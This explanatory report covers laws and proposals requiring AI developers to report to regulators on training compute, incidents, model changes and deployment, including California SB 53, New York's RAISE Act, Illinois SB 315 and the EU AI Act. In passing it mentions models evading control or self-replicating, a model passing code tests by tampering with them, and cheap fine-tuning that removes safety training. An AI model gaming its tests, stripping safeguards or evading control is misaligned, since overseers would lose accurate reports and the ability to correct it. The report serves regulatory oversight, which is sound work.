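# Mandatory reports by AI developers to regulators on training, model changes and deployment

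## What developers must tell regulators, and under which laws

Several governments now require the companies that build the most capable AI models to report on those models to a public agency. A filing is a document that a developer must send to a government body, whether or not the public sees it. It can cover how a developer trains its models, what it changes in them afterwards, and why it decides to release them or use them inside the company. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each enacted rules that cover part of this, but no enacted law requires one annual filing on all three subjects.

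Governments want filings because developers know things about their models that outsiders cannot observe, such as what data went into a model, how it behaved in tests before release, and what work it already does within the company. Officials and customers can query the finished product but see little else. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry, listing data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before deployment, and effects after release.

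California's legislature gave a similar reason when it passed its own law, SB 53, later that year. In the statute's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. But they wrote that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient", and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardized.

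### Training, deployment and internal use

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers run very large quantities of text, images or code through the model and adjust the weights as they go. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, is the usual measure of the effort. Post-training follows the first large run and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to favor outputs that score well. Developers can repeat post-training after release, so the model behind a product can change while its name stays the same.

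Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it lets an outside party use, copy or modify it, or build it into other software. Giving the model to an outsider mainly for development or testing does not count, and neither does using it internally. A company may use a model for its own research well before any customer can, and a duty that begins at deployment does not cover that period.

### Publishing, filing and asking permission

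SB 53 requires both public disclosures and confidential filings. A large developer must publish its frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and a transparency report when it deploys a model. It may redact either document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Summaries of risk from internal use and reports of safety incidents go only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Both are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must restrict access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

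Licensing, unlike reporting, requires a developer to get an agency's approval before acting. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS. None of the three state laws adopted licensing. A developer in California files its documents and goes ahead, and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to hold back a release. John Bailey defends that choice in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calling mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

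The federal government has come closer to licensing than the states have. According to CSIS, the White House considered a pre-release review after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026, but the executive order that followed in June set up only a voluntary program. That same month, however, the government used an export control directive to block people who are not US citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

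### What makes a report due

Four kinds of event can trigger a report: a date, a change, a deployment or an incident.

Under SB 53, large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

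Under SB 53, a large developer that materially modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A developer that changes a model must publish a new transparency report only when it deploys a "substantially modified version". SB 53 does not define that phrase and leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification qualifies.

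Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report must give the release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. SB 53 does not require a separate notice to the agency, which can learn of a new model from the public report.

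The shortest deadlines are for reporting incidents. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation group METR.

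The definition of an incident matters as much as the reporting deadline. In California, the theft of a model's weights qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under the EU's code of practice, a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, is reportable within five days. A developer whose most capable model was stolen might therefore have to report the theft to EU regulators but not to California's.

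### How the rules developed

These rules began with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump later rescinded. Its most lasting element was a training-compute threshold for identifying the most capable models, which CSIS says is still the reference point for most state bills.

In June 2024 the European Union enacted its AI Act. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. They must also keep technical documentation, as must developers of smaller models. The act's wording is broad, and a voluntary code of practice supplies the detail. According to Kodama and Chen, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the code's safety chapter and have had to follow it since August 2025, with enforcement due to begin in August 2026. Meta declined to sign. Companies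 that do not sign must show by other means that they comply with the act, and can expect more requests for information from the EU AI Office, including about changes to their models throughout the models' life.

California's first attempt, SB 1047, went further than any of its successors. It would have required developers to have safety protocols and a full shutdown capability before training began, undergo annual independent audits, and report incidents within 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

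Newsom then asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead work that became the June 2025 California report. Its guiding idea was "trust but verify". Companies would publish information about their systems under clear standards, and independent evaluators, whistleblowers and incident reports would help verify it. The report took no position on any bill, but the legislature drew on its principles for SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. The law took effect on January 1, 2026.

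SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. CSIS reports that legislators added a requirement to retain an outside evaluator in July 2025, then removed it before passage. A large developer must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it does not have to use any. The law does protect whistleblowers and penalize false statements, so it does not rely on trust alone. The transparency report does not have to cover data acquisition at all, although the California report listed it as an information gap.

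New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. Later amendments brought its scope close to that of California's SB 53, but the act requires more detailed frameworks. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), or on July 7, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The act is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which provides some of the verification that California left optional. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties do not begin until January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright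 Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

CSIS attributes the resemblance between these laws to the small circle of companies, researchers and advocacy groups that took part in developing all of them. Rishi Bommasani, for example, was a lead writer of the California report and a vice chair of the EU code's working group on transparency. CSIS also observes that the most demanding state bills failed while those that mirrored existing industry practice became law. As a result, the largest developers were already writing much of what the states now require.

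### Which law covers which subject

The state laws require developers to report very little about training. SB 53 counts post-training toward the compute threshold that determines whether the law covers a model, but the transparency report need not describe the training data or methods. The EU requires more, because the technical documentation that developers must keep for the AI Office covers the training process.

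SB 53 requires a new public report when a developer deploys a substantially modified model, and the New York and Illinois laws are broadly similar. California does not require a report solely because a developer makes an important change to a model it keeps in-house, although the next quarterly summary may cover the risks. The EU AI Office can request information about modifications at any stage.

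Deployment is the best-covered subject. All three state laws require frameworks that deal with catastrophic risk, and in California the framework must explain how the developer weighs its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. In Europe, signatories of the code send the AI Office a safety and security report, called a Model Report, on each covered model.

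New York and Illinois require large developers to keep information about their ownership and business on file with the state, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes. California has no equivalent requirement. In Illinois, developers must also pay fees, and the state's emergency management agency will run the reporting system, according to the official digest in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Sources differ on the Illinois deadline for reporting incidents. Future of Privacy Forum, writing before the governor signed the bill, gives 72 hours, while CSIS gives 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life.

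| Law | Report | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Summary of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority if danger is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| California SB 53 | Transparency report | The public | By deployment of a new or substantially modified model |
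| California SB 53 | Frontier AI framework | The public | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incident | State agency | 72 hours |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Ownership and business information | State agency | Kept current |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | 72 hours or 15 days (accounts differ) |
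| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Ownership and business information | State agency | Kept current |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident | EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU code of practice | Model Report | EU AI Office | Around a model's release |

More state rules may follow. Massachusetts and Michigan have considered similar bills, and in December 2026 California legislators introduced AB 1, on independent oversight and emergency orders, and SB 27, on monthly reports of computing use (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026).

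### Whether federal law will replace the state rules

Congress can preempt state laws, meaning displace them with a federal rule. As of early December 2026 it has not preempted the state frontier AI laws, despite several serious attempts to get it to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would preempt them.

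The administration's main argument is that 50 separate regimes would make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, according to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. This argument is weaker against these three laws than against state AI regulation in general, because their heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue and they overlap so much that Davis Wright Tremaine already treats them as a de facto national standard. CSIS argues instead that the states have tested approaches Congress could now adopt.

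A draft bill from two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would combine a federal standard with preemption of state laws. They invited comments on it on June 4, 2026 (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but let them regulate what happens after deployment. Future of Privacy Forum expects the draft to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most. It also warns that the boundary between development and deployment is hard to draw, because a rule about a released product can require changes to how a developer trains or tests it.

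Only the frontier-model provisions of the wider draft have become a formal bill. On July 23 the same two members and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Large developers would register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and send that official their incident reports, annual audit reports and reports on catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports. The bill would thus move most filings to the federal government and require additional ones.

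The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions no three-year limit on the bill's preemption clause. It describes a ban on "new substantive obligations" concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reporting. But it also names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause targets, which leaves some doubt about whether the ban would affect duties already in force.

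LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, which Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight but not end the patchwork of state laws. California's SB 53 already lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal rule on incident reporting that is at least as strict as the state's. A developer may then comply with California's incident rules by following the federal one.

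## Working out who must file and reporting how a model was trained

Developers have to work out for themselves whether a frontier AI law applies to them, since no agency notifies them. The answer depends on the amount of computation used to train each model and the revenue of the developer's corporate group.

California and New York use the same two tests. The compute test applies only to foundation models, which are trained on broad data, produce general-purpose output and can be adapted to a range of tasks, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model, and the company that trains it is a frontier developer. A system that only forecasts the weather would probably fall outside both laws, however much computation its training took.

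The $500 million revenue test for large frontier developers uses the combined gross revenue of a company and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. SB 53 treats companies as affiliates when one controls the other or the same owner controls both. A laboratory with no sales of its own is therefore a large developer if its parent company earns enough. Because the test is based on the previous year's revenue, a start-up whose sales first pass $500 million in 2027 does not become a large developer until January 2028.

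Most of SB 53's requirements apply only to companies that meet both tests (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A smaller company above the compute threshold must still provide a basic transparency report and incident reports, but not a framework or quarterly summaries.

The definition of a frontier developer on the California Department of Technology's website covers anyone who has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one, and who has used or intends to use enough computing power to pass the threshold. A company that plans a large enough training run is therefore a frontier developer from the day the run starts. A company that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model with a little extra compute does not appear to qualify, because it has not itself used 10^26 operations.

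### Estimating training compute

Engineers usually estimate the training compute of a language model with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mainly the model's weights, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training data. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The total number of operations in training is therefore about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues popularized this formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

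Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design known as mixture of experts. The formula counts only the active parameters in these models, because the idle ones add almost no arithmetic.

Take a model with 600 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (6 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations

This is below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. But suppose the developer then uses another 3.5 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts post-training too, so the total is 1.07 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model. It crosses the threshold when the reinforcement learning is 80 percent complete. If the developer planned both stages from the start, it was already a frontier developer when it began the first.

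The European Union's threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training exceeds that threshold. The model in the example would pass it after about 2.8 trillion tokens, 14 percent of the way through its first training run. Under a recital to the act, the total also includes operations used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data.

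For a model this close to the Californian threshold, whether the law applies depends on what the developer counts. If the developer had overestimated the compute used for reinforcement learning by a quarter, the true total would be exactly 10^26 operations, and the law covers only models above that figure. The rule of thumb is also less reliable for reinforcement learning than for the first run. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a task, using about two operations per parameter for each token, and the developer may then train on only some of them. SB 53's definition does not specify how to measure compute, and it does not mention synthetic data generated by a different model or training runs that the developer abandoned.

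A developer can check its estimate against its hardware records by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieved and the length of the run. For example, 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 percent of that peak, perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second. They would finish the first run in the example in about 21 days. If the records showed 40 days of training on those chips, the developer would have to explain the difference.

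### What compute thresholds miss

Training compute is a proxy for what a model can do, and the relationship changes as algorithms improve. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* estimates that algorithms double in efficiency about every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations by using 5 × 10^25 operations in 16 months, or 10^25 in about four and a half years. A fixed threshold would exempt the newer model while still covering the older, equally capable one.

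Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *Analyzing SB 27* that this is already a practical problem, because a newly trained model below even 10^25 operations can probably outperform larger models that are several months old. They worry that companies could avoid the bill's limits by doing much of their AI research with models just under the threshold. They make this criticism even though they support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

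A threshold based on training compute also leaves out computation that happens after training. A model may perform much better when its developer lets it work on each problem for longer or gives it better tools, and neither adds to training compute. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, creates a similar gap because the small model can acquire many of the large one's abilities with a fraction of the training compute.

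The number of models above the threshold is likely to grow. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations. A projection cited in an article on the legal site JD Supra puts the number at around 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, if trends continue. By then many of them may be routine products. The revenue test would still exempt small companies from the heaviest duties, but large developers would have to publish reports on models well behind the frontier.

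Recent proposals in the United States have moved toward the EU's figure. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that AB 1, the California bill on independent oversight, would lower the state's threshold to 10^25 operations. Rijo (2026) reports in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that a draft federal bill linked to Anthropic would combine a threshold of 10^25 operations with a $500 million revenue test. SB 27 would use research spending instead of revenue, applying to developers that have trained a model above 10^25 operations and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development, including compute and staff pay, over the past 12 months.

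| Law or proposal | Training compute | Financial test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million revenue for large developers | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | $500 million revenue for large developers | In force from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | 10^25 | None | In force |
| California SB 27 | 10^25 | $1 billion research spending | Bill |
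| Federal draft linked to Anthropic | 10^25 | $500 million revenue | Draft |
| 2024 US federal reporting rule | 10^26 | None | Never adopted |

Unlike a revenue test, a research-spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory before it had much to sell. But Lifland and colleagues point out that only spending on models above 10^25 operations would count toward the $1 billion threshold, so a company might stay below it by shifting work to smaller models.

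By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider federal and international thresholds and the views of academics, industry and open-source developers. It must also consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. The department can only recommend, so the threshold stays at 10^26 until legislators change it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out laws like SB 53, counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

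Those criteria favor compute over a test of what the model can do. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and an auditor can check the estimate against hardware records. Capability tests cannot be run until there is a model to test, and their results depend on how hard the testers try. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide who must report, even though it is a poor measure of danger. The EU allows for some of the error. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its capabilities and number of users, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no such risk.

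### Registering with the regulator

A large developer covered by the RAISE Act must file a disclosure statement with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. The statement lists every name the company does business under and the addresses of its headquarters and New York offices. A privately held company must also identify everyone who has owned 5 percent or more of it at any time in the past five years. The developer must renew the statement every two years and whenever its ownership changes.

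After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for not filing the statement or not correcting false information in it. That adds up to $365,000 over a year, which is little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The state's attorney general can seek much more, as much as $1 million the first time a developer breaks the law and three times that for a repeat, and Wiley lists a missing disclosure statement among the violations.

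New York can use the statement to see who owns a developer, including any foreign or hidden owner with a large stake. This matters because some of the biggest AI companies are private and do not publish a full list of shareholders. The statement does not cover the developer's models, which New York will learn about from public transparency reports, quarterly summaries and incident reports.

EU registration instead begins with the model. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission tells developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins. The EU AI Office should therefore learn of a large model during training, months before customers do. The developer can include arguments against the presumption of systemic risk in its notification.

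California requires neither kind of registration. If a company wrongly concludes that SB 53 does not apply to it, the Office of Emergency Services receives no document that would reveal the mistake.

### Three templates for a training report

The most detailed American plan for reporting on training came from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which mainly administers export controls. In September 2024 the bureau proposed a rule to carry out President Biden's executive order on AI, relying on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president gather information on industries important to national defense. Companies would have reported every three months on training runs above 10^26 operations and computing clusters with a peak above 10^20 operations per second, according to the proposal in the Federal Register (2024). They would also have had to answer the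 bureau's questions about their reports, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

Each report would have covered the past quarter and any activity planned for the following six months. A company that no longer met the thresholds would still have had to file seven quarterly reports confirming that it had nothing to add. Those reports would have spanned almost two years, long enough for the bureau to notice if the company resumed large-scale training.

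The rule never took effect. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the executive order behind it as "now-repealed". But the bureau had already carried out one round of mandatory reporting through a survey it sent in January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models.

The EU's version is the model documentation form in the transparency chapter of its code of practice. Developers that sign the chapter complete a form for each general-purpose model, keep it up to date and retain old versions for ten years. They do not routinely send it to anyone, but the AI Office and national authorities can request the parts they need. Companies that build products on the model receive a shorter set of information.

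SB 27 takes a third approach. State Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill on December 7, 2026, with Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor. It would require the largest developers to publish monthly reports on their models and their use of computing resources, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026) reports that Becker expects the bill to apply to five laboratories, which he did not name.

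These three templates serve different purposes. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to know whether the defense industry could obtain reliable models and whether adversaries could misuse them. The EU form helps regulators and business customers understand a product. SB 27's report would help the state enforce a limit on how much compute a developer devotes to making AI more capable. None covers everything a regulator might want to know about training.

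### What each part of the report can tell a regulator

A figure for total compute shows whether a model falls under the law and how it compares in scale with earlier ones. The EU form requires this figure along with the length of training and the energy consumed. Under the 2024 proposal, companies would also have told the bureau about planned large training runs up to six months before they began. A regulator could use that time to prepare tests or hire specialists. But total compute does not show how efficiently the developer used it, and two models trained with the same amount can differ widely in ability. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the use of compute thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024).

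The EU form is the most demanding of the three on training data. Developers describe the types of data, where the data came from (such as web crawling, licensed collections, users or other models), how much there was, how they selected and cleaned it, and how they looked for unsuitable sources and bias. These answers can alert a regulator to possible copyright or privacy violations and show whether a developer tried to remove hazardous material, such as detailed work on dangerous viruses. They cannot show whether the filtering succeeded, because even a small share of a data set of trillions of tokens can contain a lot of text. They also don't show what the model learned from the remaining data.

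The EU form also covers training methods. A developer describes the model's architecture, the main stages of training, the important design choices and the reasons for them, and what it trained the model to optimize. The 2024 proposal focused more narrowly on how developers train models to respond to different kinds of input, because the government wanted to know whether military products could rely on the models. A description of training methods is most useful for deciding what to ask next. For example, if a developer says that it rewarded a model for passing automated tests of its code, a regulator can ask how often the model passed by tampering with the tests, which the description alone would not show. Confidentiality is important because this is the part of the report that competitors would most like to see.

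Under the 2024 proposal, anyone acquiring, developing or possessing a large computing cluster, including companies that did not train models themselves, would have had to disclose its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster at the proposal's threshold, running at 40 percent of its peak, could complete a 10^26-operation training run in about 29 days. With a list of such clusters, the bureau could have estimated how many large runs were possible in a year and compared that with the number developers reported. An unreported run would also have been harder to hide, because the cluster's owner and the developer would often be different companies. But the list would not have shown what each cluster was doing. The same chips can train a new model one week and serve customers the next, and a developer can split a run among several sites or rent capacity abroad.

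The EU form covers this subject in less detail. Developers report training time partly in terms of the hardware they used, which gives an idea of the type and number of chips, but the form has no entry for the data center's location.

Information about the security of the weights can show how easily someone might steal a model. Under the 2024 proposal, companies would have told the bureau who owned and possessed each model's weights. They would also have described how they protected the weights, both physically and against cyberattack, and how they protected the training process from tampering. California and New York require large developers to publish frameworks that cover the cybersecurity practices protecting unreleased weights. A confidential filing can go into more detail than a public framework, because attackers can read the public one. But a written account of security measures does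 not prove that they work. A regulator would learn more from the results of a simulated break-in, which none of these reports is specifically required to include.

The 2024 proposal would also have required companies to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The behaviors it listed were helping with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replicating. Companies would have had to describe what they did to improve the results. This information goes beyond training, but a regulator needs it to judge whether training produced a dangerous capability.

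### Reporting how much compute goes to safety

Unlike the older templates, SB 27 would measure how much effort goes into safety. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists three categories for the monthly figures: reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. The reports would also describe the capabilities of frontier models and include employee surveys, according to Lifland and colleagues. The surveys would cover uplift, meaning how much AI tools increase employees' own output. A sharp rise in reported uplift could be an early sign that AI was speeding up AI research, although people don't always judge their own productivity well.

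*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could produce such figures. The company would log every job on its chips, recording the hours used, the type of chip, the person or account responsible, and details such as the model or data involved. It would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as Nvidia H100 hours. AI systems and employees would together classify each job by purpose, and the company would estimate how much of its hardware was idle. In the paper's illustrative example, 64 percent of compute goes to capabilities research and 19 percent to serving customers. Monitoring for misuse and research that does not advance capabilities each get 4 percent.

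Classifying work as safety or capabilities is the hardest step. Much safety research also makes models more useful, and a company under a cap has a reason to count as much of its work as possible as safety. Dean and Larsen would count any job that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. They concede that capabilities work is hard to define precisely and that many cases will be borderline. To discourage mislabeling, they suggest that each report describe perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from those the company did not count as capabilities work. Companies would also disclose the rates they used to convert between types of chip and an estimate of the error.

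The bill itself gives developers more leeway. It measures compute in operations but lets each developer choose how to count them, Lifland and colleagues write. A company could choose a counting method, and assign its chips to different kinds of work, to make the share of its compute used for research look small. Companies with a wider mix of chips would have more scope to do this. The cap on research compute would start in April 2027, but independent checks on the figures would not start until October 2028. For those 18 months, the public and the state would have to take the figures largely on trust.

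Even accurate figures would have limits, because a safety team may need skilled people or early access to a model more than it needs chips. A company could also double the share of compute it devotes to safety by running compute-heavy experiments from which it learned little. The figures would be more informative if tracked over time. If a developer's safety share fell for six months while its total compute doubled, a regulator would have good reason to ask why.

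### Academic proposals

Academic researchers have also proposed reporting systems, and they pay more attention than legislators to who should receive which information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report safety-critical information to government, other companies and civil society, with the amount of detail depending on the recipient. A government agency might receive the full results of a test for dangerous capabilities, while other developers received only a warning about the type of risk. The proposal includes a voluntary route as well as a regulatory one, so companies could begin before any legislature acted.

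If a developer files a single public report, it has to remove whatever would help a competitor or an attacker, and the regulator loses those details too. Giving the regulator a separate confidential version addresses this problem, but outsiders cannot tell whether that version supports the public one.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simpler measure, a national register of frontier models similar to the registers governments keep in other high-impact industries. Developers would enter basic facts about each model, including its size, architecture, training compute and data, and update the entries twice a year. The register would give officials a standard list of existing models, which no US agency now has. It would probably not contain enough information for officials to judge a model's safety, but they could use it to find out which developers to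 contact when a problem arose.

New York's disclosure statement will show who owns each large developer, and the register would show what those developers have built. Combining the two would add little paperwork, because a developer has to establish most of these facts anyway to find out whether the law applies to it.

### How often developers should report

How often developers should report depends on how fast the information changes. Ownership and office addresses change slowly, so New York's two-year renewal, with an earlier update if ownership changes, is probably frequent enough. Information about training changes much faster. The first run in the example above took about three weeks, and the leading developers release new models every few months. Under an annual schedule with a January deadline, a developer could train a model in February, release it in the spring and replace it in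 the fall before the regulator received a report on its training. Twice-yearly updates to a register would shorten the gap, but a model could still be in use for months before the next update.

Quarterly reports fit the pace of development better, particularly if they include plans. The 2024 proposal would have had developers report their plans for the next six months, so a training run that began and ended between two reports would still have appeared in one of them if the developer had planned it in advance. But plans change, and some runs grow after they begin. The EU's two-week notification covers these cases because it does not depend on the calendar. Combining quarterly reports with a similar notification would capture most large training runs with a modest burden on developers.

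SB 27's monthly schedule makes sense mainly because California's Office of Emergency Services would review the limits on research compute every quarter, and would have three reports to draw on each time. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks. At that interval, the figures would jump whenever a large training run began or ended, and a regulator would have to average several reports to see a trend. The developer would need to log its computing jobs continuously under either schedule, so more frequent reports would mainly add to the work of classifying the jobs and having someone check the results.

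Monthly figures would be harder to justify for an agency that collects information without setting limits, because it would receive twelve reports a year from each developer and could act on few of them. An annual report could still be useful for explaining training methods and data in depth, as long as the developer had already told the agency about each new model.

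## Deciding which changes to a model must be reported

Developers keep changing their models after releasing them. They train them further on new examples, adjust the filters that block dangerous requests, connect them to new tools and offer them to more customers. A reporting law has to specify which of these changes require a new report, and that choice is difficult. If every change counts, the agency receives many trivial notices and developers have a reason to delay useful fixes. But if only very large changes count, the last report on file soon describes a model that is no longer in use.

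Small changes to a model add up. A developer that increases a model's training compute by 10 percent a month will more than double it in eight months, though no single month's increase looks important.

Some dangerous changes also need very little compute. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews research from 2023 and 2024 on ways to modify a finished model. In one study, fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Yet most of the techniques in that study, which also included better prompts and access to tools, raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Other researchers cheaply removed a model's safety training while preserving most of its abilities, and some weakened it by accident when they fine-tuned on harmless data. The models in these experiments are now old,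 but a developer can still switch off a safety filter without any training.

### What a rule could measure

Added compute is the easiest test to apply, for the same reasons that compute is a convenient way to decide who must report. But it misses the removal of a filter, and it treats all training alike. Teaching a model several new languages might take more compute than teaching it to break into computer networks.

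The result also depends on which earlier version a new one is compared with. Suppose a law required a report whenever training compute rose by a third. The developer adding 10 percent a month would never have to report if it compared each version with the previous one. If it compared each version with the last one it had reported, it would have to report in the fourth month.

Measured capability is closer to what regulators care about. The developer gives the old and new versions the same test and reports the change if the score rises by more than a set amount. This comparison stops working once models approach the maximum score, because a model that already answers 90 percent of the questions correctly cannot do 20 percent better. Small tests are also noisy. On a test of 100 questions, two equally good versions that each get about half right can easily differ by seven points. A higher score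 in school mathematics may be irrelevant to safety, while a new ability to help design viruses will go unnoticed unless the developer tests for it.

A test based on safeguards would catch the removed filter. But developers adjust safeguards all the time, often because a filter is blocking harmless questions from nurses or chemistry students, and a rule that covered any weakening would require a report each time. A narrower rule could require a report only if the model answered noticeably more of a fixed set of dangerous requests after a change than before it. This would also catch accidental damage to safeguards from fine-tuning, but it would miss any new way around them that the set did not include.

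Wider deployment can raise the risk even if the model stays the same, because more people can misuse it and more businesses come to depend on it. A reporting rule based on the number of users would cover a popular homework helper but miss a powerful hacking tool offered to 50 customers. Developers also cannot count users once they have released a model's weights for anyone to download. A rule based on a list of sensitive uses, such as medical diagnosis or running a power grid, is more precise, but a hospital can use a general-purpose model without the developer knowing.

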